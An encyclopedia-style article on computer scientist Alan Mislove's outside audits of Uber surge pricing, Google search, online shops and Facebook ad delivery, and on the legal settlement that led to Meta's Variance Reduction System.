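# Alan Mislove on algorithm audits and AI accountability policy

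## Alan Mislove's career and his early audits of search, prices and online work

Alan Mislove is a computer scientist at Northeastern University in Boston who studies the algorithms of large online platforms. He and his collaborators have tested how Google personalises search results, how Uber set its surge prices and how Facebook decides who sees an ad, mostly without the companies' permission and with only the access any customer has. He is best known for the Facebook experiments, which showed that the platform's own system can skew the audience for job and housing ads by gender and race.

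Mislove was born in New Orleans and earned all three of his degrees at Rice University in Houston. Peter Druschel and Krishna Gummadi supervised his 2009 doctoral thesis on measuring online social networks and using them to design information systems. He joined Northeastern University as an assistant professor that September and, according to his curriculum vitae, served as interim dean of its Khoury College of Computer Sciences in the second half of 2021. He is now a professor and the college's senior associate dean for academic affairs. His Northeastern profile page, *Alan Mislove*, also lists time at the White House from January 2023 to August 2024.

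Mislove has done nearly all of his audits with collaborators. Christo Wilson, a colleague at Northeastern, co-wrote every study in this section. Anikó Hannák, whom Mislove and David Lazer advised as a doctoral student, was first author of three of them and is now at the University of Zurich. Two other former advisees, Taejoong Chung and Bimal Viswanath, are at Virginia Tech, according to Mislove's home page. Several others went to the kind of company the group studies. Muhammad Ali, first author of the best-known Facebook study, went to Amazon, Giridhari Venkatadri to Meta, Liang Zhang to Google and Yabing Liu to Twitter. Piotr Sapieżyński joined as a postdoc in 2017 and stayed on as a research scientist.

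### From measuring networks to auditing algorithms

Researchers who measure the internet can rarely look inside the networks they study, so they send traffic in, record what comes out and infer what the operator is doing. In 2008 Mislove co-wrote a paper on detecting whether internet providers blocked BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, and his group later released an app that lets people test whether their own provider treats some services worse than others. The same method can be used, with little change, to study a search engine by sending it queries. His team's audits also followed other practices from network measurement. The team presented its studies of online shops and Uber at the Internet Measurement Conference, and its search audit sent every query to one fixed Google address so that differences between data centres could not affect the results.

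In an algorithm audit, researchers study how a deployed system behaves by varying its inputs and recording its outputs. The early audits were all outside audits, done without the company's permission or internal data. In a cooperative audit, the company agrees to the study and gives researchers access to its code, data or staff.

In *Written Testimony of Alan Mislove* (2021), submitted to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, Mislove described two ways an outside auditor can get data. Researchers can run their own experiments on the platform. This takes deep technical skill, time and money (the Facebook work needed more than a year of preparation and over $25,000 in ads), and it mostly reveals how the platform treats the researchers' own content, which may differ from how it treats other people's. Researchers can also recruit users who agree to share what they see, usually by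 installing software. These volunteers are costly to find and seldom representative, collecting data from phones is hard, and platforms have used technical and legal means to block data collection.

The remaining option is to rely on aggregate figures that the platform supplies. The researcher has to get access, hope that the figures answer a scientific question, and trust that the company calculated them correctly. Mislove gave the example of Facebook, which had supplied academics with a data set that left out half of its US users, casting doubt on studies already published. His own early audits relied mainly on experiments and recruited users.

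### How Uber set its surge prices

In 2015 Uber multiplied its fares when cars were scarce. Passengers saw the "surge multiplier" only when they tried to book, and Uber published neither the formula nor the supply and demand figures behind it. In *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber*, Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2015) tried to reconstruct the system from the data that Uber sent to passengers' phones and to outside software developers.

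The passenger app reported its location to Uber every five seconds, and Uber's servers returned the eight nearest cars of each type, the estimated wait and the current price multiplier. The team wrote a script that imitated the app, opened 43 accounts and set the location that each copy reported. The copies covered midtown Manhattan in a grid for two weeks in April 2015, then downtown San Francisco for the next two weeks. Because each copy received data on only the eight nearest cars of each type, the team had to place the copies close enough together to avoid missing cars but far enough apart to cover a useful area. The team measured supply by counting distinct cars. A car that disappeared from the middle of the grid had probably picked up a passenger, but the driver might have logged off instead, so the team used the number of disappearances as an upper limit on the rides that passengers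 took.

The 43 phantom customers might themselves have pushed up prices. To rule this out, the team put all of them in the same spot at quiet times, such as a residential street at 4 a.m., and the multiplier stayed at 1 for the whole hour. The team then tested the method on a simulator that replayed New York's 2013 taxi records, for which they knew the true numbers. The method detected 97% of the cars and 95% of the disappearances.

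Uber's surge pricing applied 57% of the time in San Francisco and reached 4.1 times the normal fare, compared with 14% of the time and a peak of 2.8 times in Manhattan. To find out how location affected the price, the team queried points across both cities for eight days and looked for neighbouring points whose multipliers always moved together. Uber had divided each city into areas, probably by hand given their odd shapes, and set a separate multiplier for each area every five minutes. The multiplier rose when demand approached the supply of available cars and when waits grew longer. Both relationships were strongest within the same five-minute window, so the system reacted quickly.

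The team could not work out the exact formula. They fitted models that predicted the next multiplier from the current one, the wait time and the gap between supply and demand. The best result, for San Francisco's rush hours alone, was an R² of 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. Either Uber used data that outsiders could not see or the prices were very noisy.

Around Times Square, passengers who knew the map of surge areas could have paid less 10 to 20% of the time by booking a car in the next area and walking there before it arrived. In San Francisco, where the areas were larger and tended to surge together, this almost never worked. Chen and colleagues argued that the hard borders between areas made the system unfair, since two people standing a few metres apart could unknowingly face very different fares.

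Uber defended surge pricing as a way to bring out more drivers and reduce demand. The audit found a marked drop in demand in surging areas. The evidence on drivers was weaker: the share of newly appearing cars rose by only 3.7% on average, and cars already on the road did not move consistently towards the higher prices. The audit's ability to answer this question was limited because Uber gave each car a new random ID whenever it came online, so the team could not follow individual drivers. Uber's own later study, *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver-Partners* (Lu, Frazier and Kislev, 2018), found that being able to see the surge map explained 10 to 60% of drivers' decisions about where to position themselves and drew them towards areas with higher prices. Uber had an interest in that result, but it also had the records of individual drivers that Chen and colleagues lacked.

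The audit's most concrete result was the unexpected discovery of a bug in Uber's surge pricing. In February 2015, 90% of surges lasted a multiple of five minutes, but by April, 40% lasted less than a minute. The team traced the change to short lapses, mostly of 20 to 30 seconds, in which a copy of the app received the multiplier from the previous five-minute period. About 90% of the lapses affected only one copy while the others showed the current price, so one passenger with one phone could hardly have told the bug from an ordinary price change. A customer who booked during a lapse usually paid less. Chen and colleagues reported this to Uber in August 2015, and the company's engineers found that a bug was sending out-of-date multipliers to random customers. They were still repairing it when the paper went to press; Mislove told Congress six years later that Uber had fixed it.

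### Search results, shop prices and the part played by chance

Uber's multiplier was meant to depend on place and time. Search engines and shops may also tailor what they show to the person, which is harder to establish because two shoppers can see different prices by chance. An item may sell out between their searches, two data centres may hold slightly different copies of the catalogue, or the company may be running an A/B test, showing randomly chosen visitors different versions of a page to learn which works better.

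The remedy is a control account that duplicates one of the test accounts and runs the same searches at the same time. Any difference between the results of these two accounts must be noise. Suppose that 5% of prices differ between two identical Firefox users, and 12% between a Firefox user and a Safari user. The browser then accounts for only seven of the 12 percentage points. The method gives only an overall rate, so it cannot show whether a particular odd price was aimed at the customer who saw it.

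In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2013), Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues applied this to Google. They recruited 200 Google users through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and compared their results with those of fresh accounts running the same searches. On average, 11.7% of results differed because of personalisation. The team then created accounts that varied in one trait at a time and ran 120 queries from each. Only being logged in and the computer's location made a measurable difference. A longer version of the paper (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) added 100 Bing users, for whom the average was 15.8%. The team also set up ten accounts on each search engine that ran 24 news searches a day for a month and always clicked on the same news site. The favoured sites did not climb in the rankings. This counted against the strongest form of the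 "filter bubble" worry of the time, that search engines learn what people like and hide the rest. However, the team tested a limited set of behaviours and described its figures as a lower bound.

Hannák, Soeller and colleagues next studied online shops in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (2014). They had 300 recruited users search 16 retail and travel sites, and looked for different prices on the same product and for search results that put more expensive products first. They found personalisation on nine sites according to the paper's abstract, but eight according to its introduction. Many of the differences were small or harmless. Cheaptickets and Orbitz took an average of $12 off about 5% of hotels for logged-in members, and Home Depot showed Android users prices about 41 cents higher on about 6% of products.

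Expedia was the exception, because the control account there never matched its twin, though it matched other, unrelated test accounts exactly, day after day. The team worked out that Expedia was randomly sorting visitors into three groups and steering two of them toward more expensive hotels by showing those hotels near the top of the page. The company confirmed that it ran such tests.

In November 2024 Mislove told the *El País* journalist Pérez Colomé, in *Los algoritmos tienen el poder de influir en la gente*, that people used to report seeing two prices for the same flight and assume discrimination. He said that after a year of designing experiments and controlling variables, his team found this was true only in very specific circumstances, such as when a site priced by country or type of device. Almost always, he said, the difference was pure chance. The claim about flights rests on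 his own account, since the 2014 paper left out airline tickets, partly because another group had already checked 25 airlines and found no evidence of price discrimination.

### Sellers on Amazon and freelancers for hire

The next study, *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (2016), examined prices set by merchants on the platform rather than by the platform itself. Chen, Mislove and Wilson recorded the offers on 1,641 best-selling products every 25 minutes over four months. They looked for sellers whose prices closely tracked a target, such as the lowest competing offer, and identified 543 who were very likely using software to set their prices. These sellers won the "Buy Box", the default purchase button through which 82% of Amazon's sales passed, more often than others, even when they were not the cheapest. The evidence that they used software is indirect,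 since a person watching rivals closely could produce the same pattern, though hardly at that pace across many products. Wilson led the work, according to Northeastern University's *Northeastern researchers find that Amazon might not always be pitching you the best prices*.

In 2017 Hannák, Mislove, Wilson and three co-authors published a study of bias on TaskRabbit and Fiverr, two sites where customers hire freelancers. Mislove told Congress the study had found that such platforms can rank candidates in ways that disadvantage women. With this study the group moved from prices to access to work, which it also studied in its experiments with Facebook job ads.

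The search data date from 2012 and 2013, the shop data from 2014 and the Uber data from 2015. The companies have changed their systems since, so the results describe how those systems worked then. Mislove told Pérez Colomé that understanding one system takes months or years, and that it has often changed by the time an experiment is ready. The method stays useful for longer, so the team released much of its code for others to rerun.

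### Ethics of collecting web data

An outside auditor uses a company's servers without asking and may get in the way of people who work or shop there. Mislove and Wilson's guide for researchers in this position, *A Practitioner's Guide to Ethical Web Data Collection*, came out in 2018 as a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of Networked Communication*. Their audits show the rules they followed themselves.

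The researchers tried to avoid affecting people outside their studies. In the Uber study, Chen and colleagues collected no personal information, never ordered a ride and made sure that drivers could not see the simulated customers. The chair of the university's ethics board judged that the study did not need the board's review. Chen and colleagues left out Uber's rival Lyft because it revealed its raised prices only after a customer had requested a car, and false requests would have wasted drivers' time. The shopping study needed real bookings to test whether past purchases affected later results. Hannák and colleagues reserved no more than one room at any hotel, always at least a month ahead, and cancelled every booking afterwards. They paid the users they recruited and removed identifying details from the data.

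The team also aimed to take no more from a service than its question required. It estimated that its Uber study put as much load on the service, which had millions of customers, as 43 extra customers would, and considered this justified by what the public would learn.

Company rules were harder to deal with. Uber's app for drivers showed a map of surging areas that would have saved the team much work, but drivers had to sign an agreement not to collect data from it, so the researchers declined to sign and did without the map. Chen and colleagues explain on the project's website that Uber's terms of service also kept them from publishing their data, though they offer a portion on request to researchers at established institutions. Some other audits cannot be done without breaking a site's terms, and Mislove became a plaintiff in a lawsuit over whether US anti-hacking law could make that a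 crime.

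## How Facebook decides who sees an ad, and what the experiments found

Mislove and his collaborators bought ads and used the reports Facebook gives every advertiser to see whom the ads had reached. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) describes the best known of these experiments, which separated Facebook's role in choosing an ad's audience from the advertiser's.

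An ad passes through two stages. In ad targeting, the advertiser chooses which users are eligible to see it. The advertiser can pick traits such as location or interests, or upload a list of names, addresses or phone numbers, which Facebook matches to accounts to build a "Custom Audience". Facebook can also extend such a list into a "Lookalike Audience" of users it judges similar. In ad delivery, Facebook chooses which of the eligible users see the ad.

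Facebook makes that choice by auction. Each time there is room to show a user an ad, it ranks the ads for which that user is eligible and shows the one with the highest "total value". Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, give the formula:

total value = (advertiser's bid × estimated action rate) + ad quality

The estimated action rate is the probability, predicted by Facebook's machine-learning system, that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. Ad quality is a score that is lower for scams and clickbait. Advertisers usually set a budget and let Facebook bid on individual users for them.

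Suppose a logging company and a supermarket each bid $2 a click for job ads of equal quality. Facebook predicts that a certain man has a 3% chance of clicking the logging ad and a 1% chance of clicking the supermarket ad. The bids are worth six cents and two cents, so he sees the logging ad. If the predictions for a certain woman are reversed, she sees the supermarket ad, although neither company mentioned gender.

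### Audits of targeting and privacy

Early concern centred on targeting. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica bought housing ads that excluded users by "ethnic affinity", and Facebook then banned certain attributes for such ads. In 2018 Mislove and several co-authors showed that advertisers could still target by race, either through interests that correlate closely with it or by uploading a list of people chosen by race from public records. Another 2018 audit that Mislove co-wrote tested the notices that tell users why they are seeing an ad. Ali and colleagues recount that these explanations were incomplete and sometimes misleading. Giridhari Venkatadri, Mislove and others proposed a remedy called Treads, in which an outside group buys a separate ad for each attribute and targets it at volunteers who have that attribute. A volunteer who sees the ad learns that Facebook has recorded it.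 The team used Treads to show people the data that Facebook had obtained about them from data brokers, and some of that data was wrong.

Venkatadri, Mislove and colleagues also found that advertisers could reach users through phone numbers those users had given Facebook to secure their accounts. The US Federal Trade Commission included this practice in a much wider privacy case, which Facebook settled for $5 billion in July 2019. The settlement barred Facebook from using phone numbers for advertising if it had collected them for security features.

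### How the 2019 study measured delivery

It was harder to find out whether Facebook itself was skewing audiences. When the US housing department sued the company over its ads in March 2019, it replied that the department had "no evidence" that Facebook's delivery system discriminated. A few days later, joint first authors Muhammad Ali and Piotr Sapieżyński released a study with Mislove, Aleksandra Korolova (then at the University of Southern California), and Miranda Bogen and Aaron Rieke of Upturn, a non-profit in Washington. The team spent over $8,500 on hundreds of ads.

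Facebook tells advertisers the gender, age and location of the people an ad reached, but not their race. Ali and colleagues inferred race from location, using North Carolina's public voter records, which list each voter's name, address and race. They divided the state's largest local television markets into two groups, one including Raleigh and the other including Charlotte. For audience A, they uploaded a list of 400,000 white voters from the Raleigh group and 400,000 Black voters from the Charlotte group. If Facebook reported a viewer in Raleigh, the team counted that person as white.

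Suppose an ad reaches 600 people in the Raleigh group, 300 in the Charlotte group and 100 somewhere else. Without the last 100, the audience appears to be two-thirds white, but that may be because people around Raleigh use Facebook more. To check, the team can run the same ad to audience B, which reverses the races, with Black voters from the Raleigh group and white voters from the Charlotte group. If location explains the result, the second run will also reach 600 people around Raleigh and 300 around Charlotte, and the combined audience will be half white. If race explains it, the regional numbers will flip and the combined audience will still be two-thirds white.

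The team claimed skew only when two ads that ran at the same time, with the same targeting, reached different mixes of people. A single ad's audience could be uneven without skew, because Facebook may find accounts for more voters of one race, or one group may be online more when the ad runs.

### Budgets, pictures and invisible pictures

The first experiment tested whether an ad's budget affects who sees it. Earlier research by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker had found that ads for science and engineering careers reached more men than women, even though women were likelier to click. Lambrecht and Tucker suggested that this was because women cost more to reach. Ali and colleagues ran one ad with daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50. The audience went from over 55% men at the lowest budgets to under 45% men at the highest. An advertiser with a small budget may therefore get an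 audience with a smaller share of women, whatever the ad contains. In the later experiments, the team gave all the ads it compared the same budget.

The next test compared an ad for bodybuilding with one for cosmetics, both open to adults of any gender. Facebook showed the bodybuilding ad to an audience that was over 75% male on average and the cosmetics ad to one over 90% female. Because the targeting, timing and budget were identical, the difference had to come from the ads themselves. The team then stripped each ad down to its link, with no text and a blank image. The audience was now 48% male for the bodybuilding ad and 40% male for the cosmetics ad. Restoring the text and headline made little difference, but the skew returned when the team restored the picture.

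The skew was there from the start of each run, before many people could have responded, which suggests that Facebook wasn't learning it from men clicking more on bodybuilding ads and women on cosmetics ads. The team also swapped the pictures on two ads that had been running for six and a half hours. Within an hour the gender proportions had reversed, although there was no significant change in how often men and women clicked.

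To rule out viewers' reactions more firmly, the team used pictures that people could not see. It chose five that would stereotypically appeal to men and five that would appeal to women, and made each 98% transparent. They looked like white squares on the screen, but the image files still held the pictures. Facebook still showed them to different audiences. When the ads were open to all US adults, men made up 58% of the audience for the masculine pictures and 44% for the feminine ones. The gap was smaller, 43% against 39%, when the team targeted accounts matched to random phone numbers. In both cases, the invisible pictures reached audiences similar to those of the visible ones.

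This strongly suggests that Facebook's software classifies each picture automatically and uses the result to decide who sees the ad. The experiment rules out viewers' reactions to these ads as the cause, but the software may have learned its associations from how people responded to earlier ads.

### Job and housing ads

Advertisers pay for some kinds of skew. An ad for the year's best country albums reached an audience that was 80% white, compared with 13% for a hip-hop version and 45% for a general list of albums. Ali and colleagues accepted that one could see this as the system working as intended. But US law prohibits discrimination in job and housing ads.

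The team advertised 11 kinds of job, using five pictures for each and linking to real vacancies. In the most extreme cases, Facebook showed the ads for lumber jobs to an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% female, and the audience for taxi driver ads was 75% Black. Competition from other advertisers could not explain these differences, because the team bid for the same users at the same time and with the same budget for every ad.

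The evidence on race is a little weaker than the evidence on gender. The job ads went to a single larger audience, without the reversed version as a control, so regional differences in the demand for certain work could explain part of the racial skew. Kaplan and colleagues later advertised the same 11 kinds of job using reversed audiences in Florida and North Carolina, and again found clear racial differences between industries.

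For housing, the team did use both audience A and audience B. It varied whether the advertised home was for rent or for sale and whether it was cheap or luxurious. The estimated Black share of the audience ranged from 51% for cheap houses for sale to over 72% for luxury rentals. An unrelated ad linking to Google, run at the same time, had a Black share near the top of that range. Compared with the Google ad, Facebook showed the cheap houses for sale to more white users and fewer Black ones. The high Black share for luxury rentals was close to the Google ad's, so it isn't evidence that Facebook was steering those rentals towards Black users. The team found little gender skew in the housing ads.

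These results describe only the ads that the team ran. The gender results cover only men and women, and the race results cover only Black and white users. About 10% of delivery in the race experiments fell outside the chosen regions, where the team could not infer race. The first version of the paper put this figure at 40 to 50%, which the team corrected. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023), which Mislove co-wrote, provides some evidence from other advertisers' ads, which recruited users saw in their own feeds. To separate delivery from targeting, the researchers looked at ads whose buyers had kept Facebook's default, broadest targeting. Among these, delivery skewed scams towards Hispanic participants.

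Facebook asked Ali and colleagues to label the racial figures in their charts as estimates, and they did. In an earlier lawsuit, the company had argued that advertisers are "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ..." The experiments make that position hard to defend, though the team left the question of legal liability to lawyers.

Shortly before the study came out, Facebook had also agreed in a settlement to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code. Its Special Ad Audiences, a version of Lookalike Audiences for those ads, also dealt with targeting. Ali and colleagues argued that limits on targeting do nothing about delivery and may increase its influence, because a broader target audience gives Facebook more people to choose from. Turning off the predictions of relevance would not be enough either, since the budget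 experiment showed that price can also skew an audience.

### Could qualifications explain the skew?

A platform could defend these results by arguing that it shows job ads to people who are qualified for the work. US employment law allows advertisers to prefer people who meet genuine job requirements, and the 2019 study did not control for qualifications. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann set out to do so in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021).

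They compared pairs of jobs that require similar skills at employers with different proportions of women. Someone who can deliver pizza for Domino's can also deliver groceries for Instacart, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men, while over half of Instacart's were women. The other pairs were software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller. If Facebook were only matching people to jobs they could do, both ads in a pair should reach the same proportion of women.

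They ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn, a professional networking site. On Facebook, the gender difference was statistically significant in all nine runs and followed the existing make-up of the workforce. On LinkedIn, eight runs showed no significant difference and one was barely significant. The comparison shows that a large platform can deliver job ads with little or no measurable gender skew. The two tests were not quite equivalent, however, because LinkedIn does not report viewers' gender. The researchers had to infer it from each viewer's county, which LinkedIn withheld for 31 to 43% of ad views.

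In these runs, the team had asked both platforms to find people likely to apply. It then asked Facebook to show the ads to as many people as possible. The gaps narrowed but remained significant in seven of nine runs, so the advertiser's choice of goal can increase the skew without being its only source.

This answers the objection about qualifications fairly well, at least for gender in three kinds of work. The researchers assumed that the paired jobs had equivalent requirements rather than measuring each user's skills, but it is hard to see what skill would separate a pizza driver from a grocery driver. Differences in interest could also explain the skew, as women may be more inclined than men to click on an ad for a job at a jeweller's. Imana and colleagues argue that predicted interest is not a job qualification and may not legally justify the skew, though they acknowledge it is unclear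 whether the relevant law covers ad platforms. Korolova worked on both this study and the 2019 one. Imana and colleagues also cite a replication by a separate group, AlgorithmWatch, which found similar skew in job ads shown to Facebook users in Europe.

### Political ads

Many of the same researchers next asked whether Facebook's predictions also affect whom a political campaign can reach. For *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, published in 2021, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues registered as political advertisers and spent over $13,000. They mostly copied ads from the campaigns of Donald Trump, a Republican, and Bernie Sanders, who was seeking the Democratic nomination. When they targeted a balanced list of North Carolina voters, the audience was 69% Democratic for the Sanders ad and 39% Democratic for the Trump ad.

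Campaigns also paid more to reach users on the other political side. The team ran both ads for a week in August 2019 and asked Facebook to reach as many different people as possible rather than seek clicks. By the end, reaching 1,000 liberal users had cost $21 for the Sanders ad and over $40 for the Trump ad. Among conservative users, the Trump ad reached 21,792 people and the Sanders ad reached 17,964.

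As with the transparent pictures, the team tested whether users' reactions were responsible. It ran ads that looked identical, each with an American flag and an appeal to register to vote, and anyone who clicked went to the same government website. When Facebook's software inspected the linked page, though, the team's server gave it Trump material for one ad and Sanders material for the other. Users could not tell the ads apart, but reaching the first 1,000 people in an audience still cost 1.4 times as much with the ad that Facebook took to be from the opposing political side.

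The effect was weaker in larger audiences and disappeared when the team used lists of political donors instead of voters, possibly because Facebook knew too little about the donors. The experiments also covered only two candidates, and campaigns with longer histories on the platform might get different results.

The findings complicate proposals to protect political debate by restricting ad targeting, as Google had recently done for election ads. Such restrictions give the platform more control over who sees a message, and advertisers may find ways around them. Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting*, studied Facebook ads from the run-up to the 2022 US elections and found that political advertisers used stand-ins for the traits that Facebook had removed from its targeting options.

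### People pictured in ads

The 2019 study was inconclusive on whether the race or gender of the person pictured in a job ad affects who sees it. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with 100 stock photographs, balanced by age, gender and race, in otherwise identical ads for a university careers guide. They improved the method for inferring race by using whole states instead of media regions, which cut the share of delivery outside the target areas to under 1%.

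Ads that pictured Black people reached an audience that was 73.8% Black, compared with 56.3% for ads that pictured white people. Facebook showed women more of the ads that pictured children. But the audience for pictures of teenage girls was 56.6% male, and men aged 55 and over saw a disproportionate number of the ads with younger women, so Facebook was not simply matching people with others like themselves.

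Stock photographs also differ in lighting, clothes and expression, so the team generated artificial faces and tried to change only the apparent age, gender or race, though the software also tended to widen the smile when it made a face look female. The racial skew was much the same as with the photographs.

Finally, the team placed these faces in job ads and declared them to Facebook as employment ads, which made them subject to the stricter targeting rules introduced after the 2019 settlement. The skew was smaller but still there. An ad for lumber work reached an audience that was 55% Black when it pictured a Black man and 28% Black when it pictured a white man. Across all 11 job types, picturing a Black person raised the Black share of the audience by about ten percentage points. The gender of the face had no significant effect on the share of women in the audience.

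An employer who may not target by race could therefore reach more Black applicants by choosing a different picture, and one who always pictures white workers will reach fewer, probably without knowing it. Researchers have since turned to correcting this skew, which is difficult when the race or gender of many users is unknown. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) addresses that problem.

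## Testing attempted fixes in Facebook ads and hiring software

A company that wants to stop an algorithm from discriminating can withhold protected attributes, such as race and sex, from the data the algorithm uses. It can also measure the algorithm's results for each group and correct them. Facebook withheld attributes from one of its ad tools in 2019 and later built a system to correct the delivery of housing ads. Mislove and his colleagues tested the 2019 change, then audited pymetrics, a hiring-software company that combined both methods.

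### Special Ad Audiences

In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups sued Facebook for letting landlords and estate agents hide ads from protected groups. Under a settlement a year later, Facebook limited ad targeting and replaced Lookalike Audiences for housing, job and credit ads with Special Ad Audiences. It built these without using eight profile fields, including age, gender, religious views and ZIP code.

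In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019), Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues, including Mislove, tested whether this made the audiences more balanced. They uploaded lists of 10,000 New York voters with a known share of men. Facebook built a Lookalike audience and a Special Ad audience from each list, and the team ran the same ad for Google's search engine to both. When the list was all male, the people reached were over 99% male with the Lookalike audience and over 95% male with the Special Ad audience. When the list was all female, they were over 96% and 91% female. When everyone on the list was between 18 and 24, the people reached with either tool were also young, with an average age of about 22.

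Measuring race took more work because Facebook does not report it. The team had Facebook build audiences from 10,000 Black or 10,000 white voters in North Carolina, then checked how much each audience overlapped with separate lists of 900,000 Black and 900,000 white voters. To measure the overlap, the team used the rough estimates Facebook gives advertisers of how many people an ad could reach. For example, if the estimate for an audience fell from 400,000 to 360,000 when the team excluded everyone on the large list of Black voters, the audience would include about 40,000 people from that list. If Facebook could reach 80,000 people on the list in total, about half of them would be in the audience.

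The Special Ad audience built from Black voters contained 62% of the reachable people on the large Black list and 12% of those on the white list. For the Lookalike audience, the figures were 61% and 16%. The Special Ad audience built from white voters contained 36% of the white list and 10% of the Black list, compared with 42% and 17% for the Lookalike audience. Special Ad audiences were no less skewed than Lookalike audiences in these samples, though they were slightly less skewed over 20 repetitions with different voters. Most people in these audiences were on neither large list, probably because they lived outside North Carolina, so the team could not tell their race. Sapiezynski and colleagues therefore called their results "only suggestive" about the audiences as a whole.

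The bias persists because other information about a user is correlated with the missing attribute. Suppose everyone on an advertiser's list is a woman. These women are more likely than the average user to follow certain pages, visit certain websites and buy certain products. An algorithm that looks for people with similar habits will find mostly women, even if it never uses the gender field. Many habits together can reveal a person's gender even if each is only a weak clue.

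To see how the tool might work for an employer, the team built a Special Ad audience from Facebook's own staff. It generated every @fb.com email address with two to five letters before the @ sign, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to accounts. A job ad aimed at the Special Ad audience reached 88% men, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. An employer could use the tool to find people like its current workers, believe it had avoided discrimination, and still advertise mostly to men.

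The researchers criticized the method itself and did not accuse Facebook of building the tool incorrectly or breaking the settlement. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) was also considering this method. Under a rule it proposed in August 2019, a company accused of discriminating through a model could defend itself by showing that the model's inputs did not include close substitutes for protected attributes and that the model predicted something legitimate, such as credit risk. The experiments are strong evidence against relying on such a check, at least for systems with as much data as Facebook's.

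Mislove and his co-authors on the 2019 delivery study had warned that the limits on targeting could worsen skew in delivery. Suppose an advertiser can pay to reach 1,000 people. If only 1,500 users are eligible, Facebook has to show the ad to most of them, but if 100,000 are eligible, it can pick the 1,000 it considers most likely to click, who may nearly all be men. An advertiser who can target by gender can also buy separate ads for men and women to keep the numbers even, but the settlement made this impossible for housing, job and credit ads.

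Sapiezynski and colleagues confirmed that delivery could skew who saw an ad within a Special Ad audience. They advertised two kinds of job to the same audience, which they expected to be roughly balanced by gender. Women made up 72% of the people who saw the ad for supermarket jobs, while men made up 66% of those who saw the ad for jobs in artificial intelligence. They did not test whether narrower targeting would have reduced the gap, so they had no measurement to support the claim that the limits made skew worse.

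### The government's case against Facebook

The academic research did not lead to the government's original charge against Facebook, as the dates in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2022) show. A HUD official filed an administrative complaint on August 13, 2018, and HUD charged Facebook with housing discrimination on March 28, 2019, days before the delivery study came out. In April, Facebook chose to have the charge decided in federal court, which passed the case to the Justice Department. The two sides agreed to extend the deadline for a lawsuit to June 21, 2022, and the department filed its complaint and a settlement together that day.

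By then, the Justice Department did draw on the research. It alleged that Facebook had broken the Fair Housing Act through its targeting options, its Lookalike and Special Ad Audiences, and its ad delivery. To show that Special Ad Audiences still depended on sex, it cited Sapiezynski and colleagues' figures of 99% and 95% for all-male lists, attributing them only to an "academic paper in December 2019". It also cited unnamed researchers who had found that Facebook was less likely to show a housing ad to white users if the ad pictured a Black family instead of a white one.

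For delivery, though, government lawyers relied mainly on their own tests. They placed more than 150 real ads for houses in two neighbouring towns in the New York area, one over 60% Black and the other over 90% white. The ads were open to equal numbers of Black and white users with similar incomes, ages and sex, who lived near the towns but not in them. Facebook disproportionately showed white users the ads for the mostly white town and Black users the ads for the mostly Black town. The lawyers also alleged that Facebook employees had acknowledged in 2018 that removing protected attributes from the Lookalike algorithm would not be enough.

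No court ruled on these allegations. Facebook, by then renamed Meta, denied any wrongdoing in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), which a judge approved on June 27. It paid the maximum civil penalty of $115,054, about what it earned from advertising every half minute in 2021. More importantly, Meta had to stop offering Special Ad Audiences for housing ads by the end of 2022, which it did, according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* It also had to correct skew in the delivery of those ads.

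### How the Variance Reduction System works

Meta responded with the Variance Reduction System, which adjusts an ad's bids while the ad is running. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*.

Meta starts with a baseline, which is the mix of people the ad could be expected to reach. It takes the users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen any ad in the past 30 days, and gives more weight to those who have seen more ads. Once the ad is running, Meta measures what share of its impressions (the number of times it has appeared on a screen) went to each group. Meta knows users' sex from their profiles but estimates their race from surnames and ZIP codes. It then calculates the "variance" between the two mixes:

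variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of the difference between a group's share of the baseline and its share of the ad's impressions

If the baseline is half men and half women, and 40% of the ad's impressions have gone to men and 60% to women, each share differs from the baseline by ten percentage points and the variance is 10%. Meta would have to move a tenth of all impressions from women to men to match the baseline.

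To reduce the variance, the system multiplies the advertiser's bid for a particular user by a factor that makes the ad more or less likely to win the auction. A machine-learning model determines whether to raise or lower the bid, using the latest variance measurement and a summary of data about the user. The model does not receive the user's own race or sex. Meta keeps measuring the variance and adjusting the bids as the ad runs.

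Meta therefore has to estimate users' race to correct for it, whereas Special Ad Audiences left such information out. The company reported in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that the new system significantly reduced variance in simulations and A/B tests.

### What the compliance reports and outside tests found

In January 2023 Meta and the Justice Department agreed on what share of housing ads had to stay within a variance of 10% or 5%. Guidehouse, a firm that Meta proposed and paid with the department's consent, checked the results every four months. The figures below cover ads with at least 300 impressions and come from Guidehouse's fifth report, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

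| Variance limit | Share of ads required | Share achieved, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

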